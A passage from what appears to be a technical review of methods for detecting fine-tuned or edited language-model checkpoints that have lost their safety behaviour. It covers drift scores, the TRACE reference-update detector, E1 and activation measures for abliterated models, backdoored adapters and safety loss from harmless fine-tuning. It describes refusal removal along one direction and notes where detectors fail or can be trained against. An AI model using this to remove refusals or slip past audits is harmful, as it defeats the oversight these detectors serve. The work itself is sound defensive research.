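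Across the 24 healthy and DPO adapters, drift scores and attack success rates had a rank correlation of 0.72, above the pre-registered 0.60. The healthy adapters all scored near 0.001 and the DPO adapters near 0.999, and Paul attributes the correlation mainly to that divide. A yes-or-no label could correlate this strongly with compliance. If 24 adapters split evenly into two groups, and every member of one group complied more often than every member of the other, the label alone would have a rank correlation of 0.87 with compliance. The 0.72 is therefore no evidence that the score can rank drifted adapters by how harmful they are.

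Within the inverted-harmlessness group, the Frobenius norm predicted compliance with a rank correlation of about 0.99, though Paul had not registered this test in advance. Both quantities rise with the number of training steps, so the norm may only reflect how long each adapter had trained. It would also mislead an auditor who didn't already know the type of training, because the norm grew in the inverted-helpfulness group too, where compliance showed no clear trend. Paul suggests classifying the type of drift first and estimating severity only within that type.

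The labels contain errors. Paul had planned to use the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard but used the one-billion version. This smaller version missed three harmful answers from the adapter with 2,000 steps of inverted harmlessness training. In two of them, the model refused the request and then offered other help towards the same goal. Llama Guard also missed 17 harmful answers to two educationally framed requests about hate and violence, which even the healthy adapters tended to answer.

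### The failed transfer to steering-derived adapters

A classifier trained on DPO adapters had an AUROC of 0.00 on the steering-derived ones, meaning it rated every harmful adapter as less likely to be harmful than every harmless one. Paul concludes that a monitor trained on DPO adapters would class steering attacks as safe, and proposes a separate detector for each known method plus a general anomaly detector for unknown ones.

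DPO accumulates many gradient steps and spreads the change over several directions, while Paul's conversion of a steering vector gives an essentially rank-one update, so its stable rank and effective rank are close to 1 by construction. A logistic regression's flat boundary extends indefinitely beyond the data it was fitted to. When an adapter lies far outside that data, which side of the boundary it falls on may have nothing to do with harm.

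The score of 0.00 also means only that, as Paul describes it, every steering-derived adapter received a lower drift score than every DPO adapter. Since both groups count as drifted, this ordering alone doesn't establish that the steering-derived adapters looked healthy. To establish that, an auditor would need to compare their scores with those of the healthy adapters.

More basically, the steering-derived adapters didn't work. At every strength Paul tried, the model repeated the same tokens instead of producing coherent text. Llama Guard labelled this output unsafe, which gave an attack success rate of 0.994, but GPT-4o found no harmful answers among 300. Paul left six of these adapters out of the behavioural comparison because adding them would have raised its correlation from 0.72 to 0.84.

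The failure may therefore reflect a broken conversion rather than a general limit on transfer between training methods. A proper test of transfer would require coherent, harmful adapters trained without DPO. Paul suggests two other preference-training methods, KTO and ORPO. SFT on harmful answers would be a harder test because it would also separate harm from the training method. Outside researchers can't add such comparisons to the original set directly, since Paul released the spectral features but withheld the adapters for safety reasons.

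## Measuring harmful fine-tuning against reference updates

TRACE (Bao and colleagues, October 2026) compares an unknown update with stored updates of known purpose. Unlike the measures of shape, it accounts for an update's sign. Bao and colleagues used SFT for both their harmful and their harmless adapters, so a detector could not succeed just by distinguishing SFT from DPO.

### How TRACE scores an update

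The stored updates, or reference updates, have to come from the same parent model as the upload. Bao and colleagues trained three kinds, with up to 16 short runs of each:

- The harmful-compliance runs used harmful requests and answers that comply, from two public safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails.
- The refusal runs used harmful requests from the same datasets, but the answer was always one of eight fixed refusals.
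- The ordinary runs used conversations, school mathematics and programming problems.

To compare two updates, TRACE multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products over all the query and value matrices. This inner product is the cosine similarity before division by the norms. For LoRA adapters, the auditor never has to build the full matrices. The inner product of B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of

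(B₁ᵀB₂)(A₂A₁ᵀ)

and at a LoRA rank of 8 both brackets are only 8 by 8.

The next step is averaging. Let H be the average of the harmful-compliance updates, and let N be the midpoint between the refusal average and the ordinary average. TRACE then looks for the mixture of H and N that comes closest to the unknown update x:

x ≈ aH + bN, with a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0

This is a nonnegative least-squares fit. It minimises the squared distance between the two sides, and every quantity it needs is an inner product between updates. The score is the harmful part of the mixture:

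s_H = a / (a + b)

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.

Suppose each update has only two numbers. If H = (3, 1), the refusal average is (0, 4) and the ordinary average is (2, 2), then N = (1, 3). An unknown update of (1.5, 2.5) equals 0.25H + 0.75N, so its score is 0.25. Doubling the update doubles both coefficients and leaves the score at 0.25. For the update (4, 0), an exact fit would need a = 1.5 and b = −0.5. Since b can't be negative, the best fit is a = 1.2 and b = 0, and the score is 1.

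The negative of the first update, (−1.5, −2.5), points away from both H and N, so both coefficients and the score are zero. An update and its negative have identical singular values, but the first update scores 0.25.

Real updates have hundreds of millions of entries, and the fit ignores everything outside the plane that contains H and N. If the example had a third coordinate in which H and N were both zero, the update (1.5, 2.5, 1000) would still score 0.25, although its cosine with H is only 0.002. The score therefore measures the balance between the two references, and an update that barely resembles either can get any value.

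### Harmful share and score

Bao and colleagues tested TRACE on instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo 3 7B. They mixed harmful-compliance examples with ordinary ones in 19 proportions from 0 to 100%, and trained ten LoRA adapters per proportion on each model, for a total of 760 checkpoints. The rank correlation between the harmful share and s_H was 0.986 to 0.992, depending on the model. For two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, it was 0.994 and 0.960.

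The score follows the share of harmful examples more closely than their number. When Bao and colleagues varied the size of the training set from 50 to 200 examples at a fixed share, s_H changed by less than 0.02 on average. The share alone explained 92 to 97% of the variation in the score, compared with 61 to 76% for the number. Longer training doesn't explain the result. Updates grew throughout training regardless of the data, but the score of harmless runs stayed flat or fell in six of eight cases.

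The method needs few references. The correlation was already 0.919 to 0.959 with a single run of each kind, and four to eight runs of each kind did nearly as well as sixteen. A hub could therefore cover one parent model with 12 to 24 short training runs.

Each run trained an adapter on 100 examples for about 16 passes, which may imprint the training data on the weights more strongly than one pass through a large dataset would.

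### Compliance and refusal on the same prompts

Raising the harmful share also raises the number of dangerous topics in the training data, so TRACE might be detecting the topics. Bao and colleagues therefore trained adapters in pairs, using the same harmful requests, ordinary examples, example order, random seed and settings for both adapters in a pair. The only difference was that one learned to comply with the harmful requests and the other learned to refuse them.

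As the share of harmful requests rose, the compliant adapters' scores rose too, while the refusing adapters' scores stayed much lower and mostly fell. The AUROC for telling the two apart was 0.843 when 1% of the requests were harmful, 0.998 at 5% and 1.000 from 10% upwards. Exposure to harmful requests can't explain the difference, since both adapters in a pair had the same exposure.

However, the refusals were also less varied than the compliant answers, because they used only eight stock sentences. The refusal references used the same eight sentences, so TRACE may partly be detecting their wording. Update size is weak evidence that the wording matters. When at least 75% of the requests were harmful, the Frobenius norm alone separated compliance from refusal perfectly, with larger updates for compliance. A model can learn eight sentences quickly, which would keep the refusal updates small.

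Stock refusals can't explain the whole result, because TRACE also separated harmful-compliance adapters from adapters trained only on ordinary tasks, with an AUROC of 0.995 at a 5% harmful share. But the topics differ in that comparison, so a detector of long answers about dangerous subjects could pass both tests. A stricter control would pair each harmful request with a full-length, individually written refusal. Bao and colleagues did adjust for the average length of prompts and answers, and the correlation between harmful share and score was still 0.953 to 0.976.

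### Comparison with size and spectral statistics

Bao and colleagues ran five other detectors on the same adapters. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the four models.

| Detector | Harmful or ordinary training | Compliance or refusal, same prompts | Another public dataset | Newly written data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update size | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Spectral statistics | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
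| WeightWatch-SVD | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| PEFTGuard | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| CANARY | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| TRACE | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

TRACE scores best in every column, and the spectral statistics do worse than the size of the update alone. The tests in the last two columns started at a harmful share of 5%, above the range where TRACE has difficulty, and reused the same eight refusal sentences, so TRACE's near-perfect results there don't mean that it works better on unfamiliar data.

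The gap between TRACE and the spectral statistics depends heavily on the share of harmful examples. In the compliance-or-refusal comparison, the spectral statistics were close to guessing up to a share of 10%, but reached 0.90 at 50% and 1.00 at 75%. They can evidently detect a large difference in training, but they miss a few harmful examples among many ordinary ones, which is the harder case for a hub.

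The spectral baseline is also a weak version of the idea, since it uses only one layer and lacks the direction features that Paul used. TRACE uses every layer, though in a separate test its correlation stayed at or above 0.968 when it used only a quarter of them, spaced evenly through the model. Its advantage over the spectral baseline therefore comes from at least two differences, the signed comparison and the wider layer coverage. A spectral classifier that used every layer might close part of the gap.

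PEFTGuard's score of 0.15 is far below chance, so the classifier found a real difference but usually rated the refusing adapter as more harmful. At harmful shares of 1 and 2%, its AUROC was exactly 0. Bao and colleagues attribute this to poor transfer and did not reverse any scores. That is the right choice for an audit, since an auditor wouldn't know in advance that a detector's scores were reversed.

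Bao and colleagues also tested a modified version of *PEFTGuard*, so the 0.15 is poor evidence about the original. The original, by Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), is a neural network that reads whole adapter matrices to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger phrase switches on. To save memory, Bao and colleagues shrank the matrices by pooling (combining neighbouring entries) before passing them to the network. When Sun and colleagues tried something similar, replacing their first layer with average pooling, the AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.742. Sun and colleagues also report a perfect 1.000 for the original on backdoored adapters from a dataset where the modified version later scored 0.565, though the two studies used different parent models.

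WeightWatch-SVD, an adaptation of the monitoring method Watch the Weights, looks like the fairest comparison to TRACE. It uses the same references and fit, but replaces TRACE's signed inner product with a subspace overlap that ignores sign. The sign could therefore account for the whole difference between 0.57 and 0.99.

But the overlap uses only the input directions, which in LoRA adapters mostly reflect the random seed. At a LoRA rank of 8, WeightWatch-SVD keeps all eight input directions and weights them equally, so the overlap may reflect little more than the seed. Computing the overlap on output directions would better test how much the sign matters.

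*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* provides further evidence that overlap is a poor guide to an update's purpose. It projected updates onto the strongest directions of alignment training. These projections preserved more of an update's effect than random projections of the same size, whether the update taught mathematics or harmful answers. Overlap with those directions therefore indicates how strongly an update will affect the model, but not whether the effect is harmful.

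Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026) independently compared spectra with signed cosines in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*. They trained 168 LoRA adapters on seven versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and tried to identify which version each adapter was trained on. When the references came from the same task as the adapter, both methods were always right. With references from other tasks, cosines were still always right, but spectra were right only 24% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. The spectra covered all the adapted layers, so limited coverage can't explain that failure. The experiment didn't test for harm, but it supports the broader finding that an update's spectrum changes with the task, while its direction keeps information that the spectrum loses.

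These results make it likely that signed references detect small amounts of harmful training better than size or shape does. They don't show how large the advantage would be over a well-built spectral detector.

### Transfer between LoRA and full fine-tuning

Uploaders don't all use LoRA, so Bao and colleagues also trained models with full fine-tuning and built a second set of references from them. The table gives the rank correlation between harmful share and s_H, first for references and uploads trained by different methods, then with full fine-tuning for both. The last column gives the cosine between the two reference sets' harmful directions, each calculated as the difference between H and N.

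| Model | LoRA references, full uploads | Full references, LoRA uploads | Full references, full uploads | Cosine of harmful directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.967 | 0.975 | 0.940 | 0.006 |
| Mistral | 0.916 | 0.936 | 0.952 | 0.004 |
| Qwen | 0.916 | 0.963 | 0.979 | 0.003 |
| OLMo | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.951 |

In three of the four models, the harmful directions for the two types are almost perpendicular to each other, but references of one type still rank uploads of the other type well.

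Part of the explanation is that LoRA can use only a small part of the gradient. Let G be the gradient for a full weight matrix and η the learning rate. LoRA starts with B at zero, so the first step of plain gradient descent leaves A unchanged and sets B to −ηGAᵀ. The two methods then make these updates:

Full fine-tuning: ΔW = −ηG

LoRA: ΔW = −ηGAᵀA

Multiplying G by AᵀA keeps only the part of G that lies along A's rows, which are 8 random directions in a 4096-dimensional space. The cosine between the two updates is therefore only about √(8/4096), or 0.04, even though both runs started from the same gradient. The restriction largely persists because A stays close to its starting values throughout training, as Ban and Ji (2025) confirmed for Llama 2 7B in *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports a related difference,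 that LoRA-trained weight matrices contain strong new singular directions that full fine-tuning doesn't produce.

Averaging partly undoes this because different seeds keep different parts of G. Over many random A's, the average of AᵀA is proportional to the identity matrix, so the average LoRA update gets closer to the full fine-tuning update as the number of references grows. This calculation covers only a first step without Adam, so it doesn't predict the cosines in the table, and it doesn't explain why OLMo differs so much from the others.

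The remaining agreement can be informative even when the cosine is tiny. Llama's query and value matrices have about 670 million entries, and two random updates of that size would typically have a cosine of about ±0.00004. The measured 0.006 is about 150 times larger. Exceeding the random level is weak evidence on its own, because fine-tuning favours certain directions whatever the data, but subtracting N from H should remove some of that common part.

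TRACE also doesn't require a high cosine. In the three-coordinate example, an update with a cosine of 0.002 to H had the same score as one that lay entirely in the plane of H and N. The ranking holds as long as more harmful training consistently shifts the balance between two small inner products. Kawamoto and colleagues give a reason to expect some consistency. They prove that, in a simplified model of LoRA training, runs with different random starts all move downhill along the same initial gradient, so their updates agree on average. Their proof doesn't cover full fine-tuning or the later steps of a real run.

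When Bao and colleagues changed the learning rate, the number of steps or the LoRA settings, the scores stayed in nearly the same order but shifted in absolute level. A hub that flagged every upload above a fixed score could therefore have different error rates for uploaders who train with different settings.

### Ten thousand examples

To test whether the results depended on tiny datasets, Bao and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen adapters for one pass over 10,000 examples each. The ordinary examples came from 13 sources in the Tulu 3 instruction-tuning data, including mathematics, code, science and multilingual text. Harmful examples replaced 0 to 10% of these. The reference updates still came from the earlier 64-example runs.

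The correlation between harmful share and score was 0.979 for Llama and 0.992 for Qwen, with 18 adapters in each main series. Bao and colleagues repeated the paired control at shares of 1% and 5%, with three pairs per share and model. In every pair, the compliant adapter had the higher score and the higher attack success rate.

With 100 harmful examples among 9,900 ordinary ones, a share of 1%, the Llama adapters that had learned to comply had an attack success rate 38 percentage points higher than their refusing partners, and their scores were 0.257 higher. For Qwen, the differences were 12 points and 0.064. A 1% share can therefore do considerable damage, and its effect on the score varies a good deal between models.

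This is the most realistic test of TRACE so far, but Bao and colleagues removed all the safety, refusal and open-ended chat data from the Tulu mixture. Real instruction datasets often contain such material, and it could affect the score.

### Scores and attack success

The harmful share describes the training data, but the people who run a hub care about what the model will do. Bao and colleagues measured attack success on 300 checkpoints, saved at five stages of 60 training runs. They used harmful requests from AdvBench, strengthened them with four automated jailbreak methods, and had a separate classifier judge the answers.

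| Model | Rank correlation of s_H with attack success | Correlation after adjusting for training data and stage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.931 | 0.52 |
| Qwen | 0.887 | 0.31 |
| OLMo | 0.854 | 0.30 |
| Mistral | 0.716 | −0.18 |

The strong correlations in the first column may reflect the kind of data used, because each run had only one kind: harmful compliance, refusals or ordinary tasks. A score that only identified the kind of data would correlate well with attack success, as Paul's drift score did. The second column removes the effects of the kind of data and of longer training. It shows a moderate relationship for Llama, a weak one for Qwen and OLMo, and none in the expected direction for Mistral.

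The 10,000-example adapters are a better test because their share of harmful data varies in steps. Across these adapters, the correlation between TRACE score and attack success was about 0.89 for Llama and 0.92 for Qwen. But both the score and attack success rise with the share of harmful data, so the correlations don't show that TRACE could identify the more dangerous of two models with the same share.

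### Other parents and other kinds of training

References work only for the parent model they came from. In the CLIP experiment, pairs of adapters for the same task had an average cosine of 0.424 if they shared a parent and 0.0002 if they did not. A hub would therefore need to train a separate set of references for every popular parent, and identify each upload's parent before checking it.

Bao and colleagues tested only SFT, not DPO, reinforcement learning, or uploads trained in several stages. An adapter trained with DPO to prefer harmful answers might point in a quite different direction, as the DPO adapters of Nikolich and colleagues did.

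Bao and colleagues tried only one other kind of change, backdoors, using a public dataset that teaches a model to give toxic answers whenever a request contains a trigger word. With half the training examples poisoned, the backdoor worked almost every time, and the model gave toxic answers to fewer than 1% of requests without the trigger. TRACE had an AUROC of 0.232 on backdoored adapters across a range of poison rates. At rates of 25% and 50%, every backdoored adapter scored lower than every clean one, so TRACE would have passed the most heavily poisoned adapters as the safest.

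Adding a third reference, the average of 24 backdoored updates, raised the AUROC to 0.721. The improvement was uneven, with an AUROC of 0.990 for Qwen but only 0.563 for OLMo. When the third reference averaged only eight backdoored updates, the AUROC was about 0.35. The test adapters had the same trigger and came from the same dataset as the backdoored updates in the reference, so even 0.721 may be optimistic for a backdoor the auditor has never seen.

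The extra reference also made the original audit slightly worse. The AUROC for telling harmful from ordinary training fell from 0.911 to 0.875, and from nearly 1.00 to 0.954 on newly written data. The comparison of compliance with refusal was unaffected. A hub could keep adding references as it learns of new attacks, but it would have to recheck the older tests each time.

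## Detecting checkpoints whose refusals were removed

The shape of an update has so far been a poor guide to whether fine-tuning made a model harmful, but it works much better on models whose refusals someone removed by editing the weights directly, without training. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) cites a survey that found 8,608 Hugging Face repositories of models with altered safety behaviour. These models complied with 74 to 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19% for the originals.

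### An edit along one direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that refusal in many chat models depends largely on a single direction in the residual stream. Refusal removal, often called abliteration, stops the output matrices from writing along that direction. This subtracts from each matrix only its component along that direction, so every column of the weight change ΔW is a multiple of the same vector. ΔW therefore has one nonzero singular value and a top-direction energy of 1, compared with about 0.04 to 0.10 in Altaf's ordinary fine-tuning runs.

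The edit that removes refusals can be very small. In a model with a 4096-dimensional residual stream, an average direction accounts for 1/4096 of an output matrix's squared norm, so removing it changes the matrix by 1/64 of its norm, or 1.6%. An auditor can still find the edit because the whole change lies in one direction.

In theory, a complete removal should be detectable even without a reference checkpoint. If a matrix with at least as many columns as rows has no output in some direction, its smallest singular value is zero. A 4096 by 14336 matrix of noise with standard deviation s would normally have a smallest singular value of about 56s, so a value near zero would stand out. Square matrices are less useful because noise alone brings their smallest singular value close to zero. This is only a prediction from the algebra, and it fails if the edit only weakens the direction.

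### The weight measure E1

Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, built an audit around the concentration of the update. The weight measure, E1, is the top-direction energy averaged over several matrices:

E₁ = average of σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

The average covers the updates to the attention-output and last feed-forward matrices in roughly the middle third of the layers. Hurtado took the measure from Watch the Weights, the monitoring method that Bao and colleagues also adapted.

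The formula gives these values for some simple updates to a 4096 by 4096 matrix:

| Update | E1 |
|---|---|
| Rank-one edit | 1 |
| Three directions with singular values 6, 2 and 1 | 0.88 |
| Rank-8 LoRA adapter, each singular value half the previous one | 0.75 |
| Rank-8 LoRA adapter, all singular values equal | 0.125 |
| Edit spread evenly over 50 directions | 0.02 |
| Pure noise | 0.001 |

A harmless LoRA adapter can therefore score nearly as high as a refusal edit, depending on how quickly its singular values fall. A refusal edit can also score low. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compares removal methods that produce edits with ranks from 1 to 50, so a score near 1 is typical of the older methods but not guaranteed.

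The storage format and the choice of matrices can also make the measure fail. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) compared two edited releases with their originals, one stored array of weights at a time. In the Qwen release, 144 of the 1,223 arrays in the changed file differed, and all 144 write to the residual stream, as expected. But 89 of them were stored at higher precision than the original's two to six bits. Subtracting one file from the other would mix the edit with the original's rounding errors, which in such coarse formats can be larger than 1.6% of the weights.

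In the other release, of a model called Bolt, 100 of 843 arrays differed. These included query, key and value matrices but no attention-output matrices, so E1 would have had nothing to measure. Full fine-tuning normally changes nearly all matrices, so a short list of changed ones suggests a targeted edit. It doesn't prove one, because someone could fine-tune only the matrices that a refusal edit would change.

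### Fifty-seven uncensored models and 37 benign edits

Hurtado collected a registry of 273 public checkpoints from four families: Qwen, Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek, Llama and Gemma. With one workstation, Hurtado tested 71 of them on harmful requests and kept the 57 that a safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, labeled uncensored based on their answers. The comparison group had 37 benign edits: 26 instruction fine-tunes, nine merges (models made by combining the weights of several others) and two other instruction-tuned models.

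Hurtado tested how well a cut-off transfers by setting it on three families and applying it to the fourth, holding out each family in turn. The first column of results uses all the families together, and the other two come from the held-out families.

| Measure | AUROC | Uncensored models detected | Benign edits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 (weights only) | 0.90 | 72% | 11% |
| Activation gap | 0.84 | 83% | 27% |
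| Both combined | 0.95 | 90% | 11% |

An AUROC of 0.90 from weights alone is far higher than the 0.64 that the spectral baseline of Bao and colleagues reached on harmful fine-tuning. The two figures come from different models and statistics, but one would expect this gap if direct edits are concentrated and harmful training is not.

The held-out detection rate of 72% partly reflects a stricter cut-off. When Hurtado flagged every model with an E1 of at least 0.5, the measure caught 90% of the uncensored models but also eight of the 37 benign edits (22%). The cut-offs from the other families caught fewer uncensored models but raised fewer false alarms.

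With so few models, the rates are imprecise. The 95% interval is 60 to 82% for E1's held-out detection rate and 3 to 22% for its false positive rate. The families also overlap, since the distilled Qwen models share an architecture with the ordinary ones. Holding out one of the two is an easier test than holding out a new family would be.

The selection of the 57 models probably also makes the detector look better than it is. Hurtado excluded the other 14 checkpoints because they still refused. If some were failed attempts at refusal removal, they could have a high E1 without being unsafe, and a hub would have to handle those false alarms. The labels look fairly reliable. A second classifier from another developer, which judged whether answers were harmful rather than whether they were refusals, agreed on 55 of the 59 checkpoints it covered.

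### Edits that leave refusals intact or strengthen them

E1 depends only on the update's singular values, so it is the same for an update and its negative. Restoring exactly what a refusal edit removed would therefore also give an E1 of 1.

Hurtado tested two edited models that kept their refusals. In one, the edit removed a direction perpendicular to the main refusal direction, and E1 was 1.0 even though the model gave no unsafe answers. Removing the main direction instead made 75% of answers unsafe. An edit to another narrow behaviour unrelated to safety could presumably raise the same false alarm.

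For the other test, Hurtado started from a model without refusals and trained it to refuse again, using a published method for hardening models against refusal removal. The resulting model had a refusal rate of 100%, compared with 12% for a version without the hardening, and E1 was again 1.0. This result is harder to interpret because, if Hurtado measured the update from the original model, the difference still included the earlier removal, which could by itself explain the high value. The algebra is a firmer reason to expect false alarms from models that someone has made safer.

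None of the 37 benign edits was a safety-hardened model, so the 11% false positive rate is optimistic for a hub that hosts such models, as Hurtado acknowledges.

### Adding an activation measurement

Hurtado's second measure, the activation gap, does depend on what happens to refusal, but computing it requires running the model. The auditor gives the reference model 500 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on a similar topic, and records how far apart the two groups are along the model's refusal directions. The activation gap is that distance in the uploaded model divided by the distance in the reference model. It is near 1 if the refusal mechanism is intact and near 0 if someone has removed it. The model doesn't have to generate any answers, so this takes less compute than a behavioural test.

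The gap resolves the case of the perpendicular edit, where it was 0.99. But it misses some removals that spread over several directions, because it measures only one direction per layer. It can also miss removals in reasoning models, where refusal may be determined while the model writes out its reasoning, after the point where Hurtado measures the gap. E1 often catches both kinds of removal, since the edits are still concentrated in the weights.

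Hurtado combines the measures by rescaling each to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, reversing the sign of the gap so that high values mean missing refusals, and adding the two. On held-out families, the combined score detects about 51 of the 57 uncensored models, compared with 41 for E1 alone, and each flags about four of the 37 benign edits. AUROC improves less, by 0.04 over E1 (95% interval 0.005 to 0.09).

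With a cut-off chosen on all families together, the combined score flagged five benign edits: three of the 26 instruction fine-tunes and two of the nine merges. The recipe labels don't distinguish LoRA from full fine-tuning, so it isn't clear whether the three fine-tunes scored high because LoRA had restricted their rank.

All these results assume a trustworthy reference checkpoint and an uploader who isn't trying to defeat the audit. An uploader who trains specifically against both measures can produce a model that passes them and still complies with harmful requests.

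### The AMS scan and four kinds of modification

Messenger's activation-based scanner, AMS, can perform part of its scan without a reference. It gives a model 16 pairs of harmful and harmless requests and finds the direction that separates the activations for harmful requests from those for harmless ones. Its separation score is the distance between the two groups' averages along that direction, divided by their pooled standard deviation. For example, groups that average 10 and 2 with a pooled standard deviation of 2 have a score of 4. AMS repeats this for two related contrasts, one based on prompt injections and the other on requests the model should refuse.

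The first tier of AMS uses only the score. A model passes if it scores above 3.5, gets a warning between 2 and 3.5, and is rated critical below 2. The second tier compares the model with a stored copy of its supposed parent. It requires a cosine above 0.8 between their directions and a change in separation of less than 20%.

Messenger tested 14 models with up to nine billion parameters and distinguished four kinds of modification:

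| Modification | Example | Separation | Cosine with the parent's direction | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training, or training on data without refusals | Dolphin 2.9 | 1.32 | 0.38 | 95% |
| Refusal removal that shrinks the separation | Edited Llama 3.1 8B | 3.33 | 0.55 | 93% |
| Refusal removal that mainly rotates the direction | Edited Gemma 2 9B | 4.54 | 0.83 | 100% |
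| Fine-tuning that leaves both intact | DarkIdol 1.2 | 5.45 | Preserved | 97% |

The first tier flags the Dolphin and Llama models but passes the other two. According to Messenger, the second tier also catches the Gemma model, because the cosine is as low as 0.70 at some layers. But the model should pass under the stated rules, because at the layer AMS selects, the cosine is 0.83 and the separation fell by only about 15%. Whether AMS can detect this kind of edit therefore depends on how an auditor combines the results from different layers.

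Neither tier detects DarkIdol, an uncensored fine-tune of Llama 3.1 8B. Messenger measured its separation at every layer from 20% to 90% of the model's depth, and the value never fell below 4.01. The model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones internally, but answers the harmful ones anyway. Messenger suggests that the fine-tuning mainly changed how the last layers turn activations into words, but has not verified this.

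The scores are also noisy. Resampling the 16 pairs gave 95% intervals with a median width of 3.4, wider than the warning band. Messenger classified each of the 14 models using thresholds set on the other 13, and 10 classifications were correct. One of the four errors was Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3, an official instruction-tuned release that AMS rated critical. The model complied with 95% of the harmful requests, so the rating described its behaviour better than the label did. E1 could not have given this rating, because an unmodified official release has no update to measure.

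Hurtado also ran AMS on the 57 uncensored and 37 benign models. On held-out families, the first tier detected 35% of the uncensored models and flagged 6% of the benign ones. The second tier detected 42% and flagged 20%. E1 did clearly better than either tier, detecting 72% and flagging 11%. The comparison may understate what AMS can do, because Hurtado describes the second tier as comparing separation scores with the reference and doesn't mention the cosine between directions. The cosine matters most for models like the edited Gemma.

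AMS takes 10 to 40 seconds per model. Messenger's behavioural test of 20 harmful requests took two to three minutes more on the same hardware, so neither kind of scan saves much time over a short behavioural test.

### Fine-tunes that remove refusals

A weight measure would be useful for detecting models like DarkIdol, which activation measures miss. Hurtado reports that E1 "stays high" in six Qwen models trained by full fine-tuning with SFT or DPO, even as they become uncensored, but gives no values. If this holds generally, E1 would detect both direct edits and harmful fine-tuning.

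Hurtado's cut-off of 0.5 is hard to reconcile with Altaf's measurements. Even in Altaf's most concentrated update, from training SmolLM2 on shuffled words, the top direction held only 21% of the energy, far below the cut-off. The choice of matrices could explain some of the difference, because Altaf averaged over every attention and feed-forward matrix, while Hurtado averaged only over output matrices in the middle layers. Training on a few very similar examples might also produce a more concentrated update than Altaf's varied data did.

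Another of Hurtado's values looks high for the same reason. When Hurtado compared a refusal-removed Qwen3 model with its pretrained base instead of its instruction-tuned parent, E1 fell only from 1.0 to 0.77. That difference also includes all of the instruction tuning, so the refusal edit must have had about three times the energy of everything else. For Qwen3-8B, Altaf measured the instruction update at 8.4% of the size of the weights, or 0.7% of their energy. The edit would then need about 2.4% of the weights' energy, a hundred times what an average direction holds. Hurtado doesn't give the size of the Qwen3 model, and the refusal direction may be much stronger than average, but a hundredfold difference is hard to explain that way.

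Even if E1 was high in the six fine-tunes, the loss of refusals may not have been the cause. Altaf found that training Qwen on instructions, Wikipedia or code gave updates of almost the same shape, so harmless training with the same settings might have produced equally high values. Hurtado would need to repeat the six runs on harmless data to find out. If E1 stayed just as high, a hub that used it would flag full fine-tuning in general.

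## Safety lost through harmless fine-tuning

People can remove a model's refusals deliberately or train it on harmful answers, but a model can also lose its refusals when someone trains it on ordinary data without meaning to change them. Qi and colleagues drew attention to this in a 2024 paper, warning in its title that fine-tuning compromises safety "even when users do not intend to". Such an accident leaves no single edited direction to search for, so an auditor first needs to know where in the update the damage is.

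### A hundred harmless examples

A model can lose its safety training after very little harmless fine-tuning. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on examples from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. With 100 examples, training took only 25 optimizer steps (five passes in batches of 20). They measured attack success on HEx-PHI, which Paul also used, and general knowledge on MMLU.

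| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Attack success rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| Full fine-tuning, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| Full fine-tuning, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |

Qwen2.5 7B Instruct went from 7.3% to 63.6% after full fine-tuning on 100 examples. Extra safety training beforehand didn't prevent the loss of safety. A Llama model first trained on about 10,000 refusals went from 0% to 59.6%.

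These settings were harsh enough that full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples brought Llama's MMLU score close to 25%, the score expected from guessing. An uploader who trains more gently may lose less safety.

The model still seems able to recognize harmful requests after fine-tuning. After the 100-example runs, ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0% in both model families. For the Llama model with the extra safety training, starting each answer with an apology cut attack success from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing the weights.

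Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning disrupts the last layers, which turn the recognition of a harmful request into a refusal. They copied the last layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence for that location than it looks, because only a normalisation step and the unembedding come after the last layer, so the copying would work almost as well wherever the damage arose.

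They also measured how strongly the probability of a refusal responds to small changes in each matrix. After fine-tuning, this sensitivity rose 11-fold in the last layer's final feed-forward matrix, while the equivalent measure for science questions rose only 1.2-fold. But the calculation uses gradients on example refusals, and those gradients are small when the model already refuses and larger when it has stopped. The rise could therefore be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause.

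### Why unrelated training reaches safety

A few unlucky training examples do not fully explain the loss of safety. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on the 100 examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training, attack success still reached 53%, compared with 76% for a random selection.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a theory of why avoiding such gradients isn't enough. They treat all the model's weights as one long vector θ. For a small change Δθ, the loss of safety is roughly

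½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

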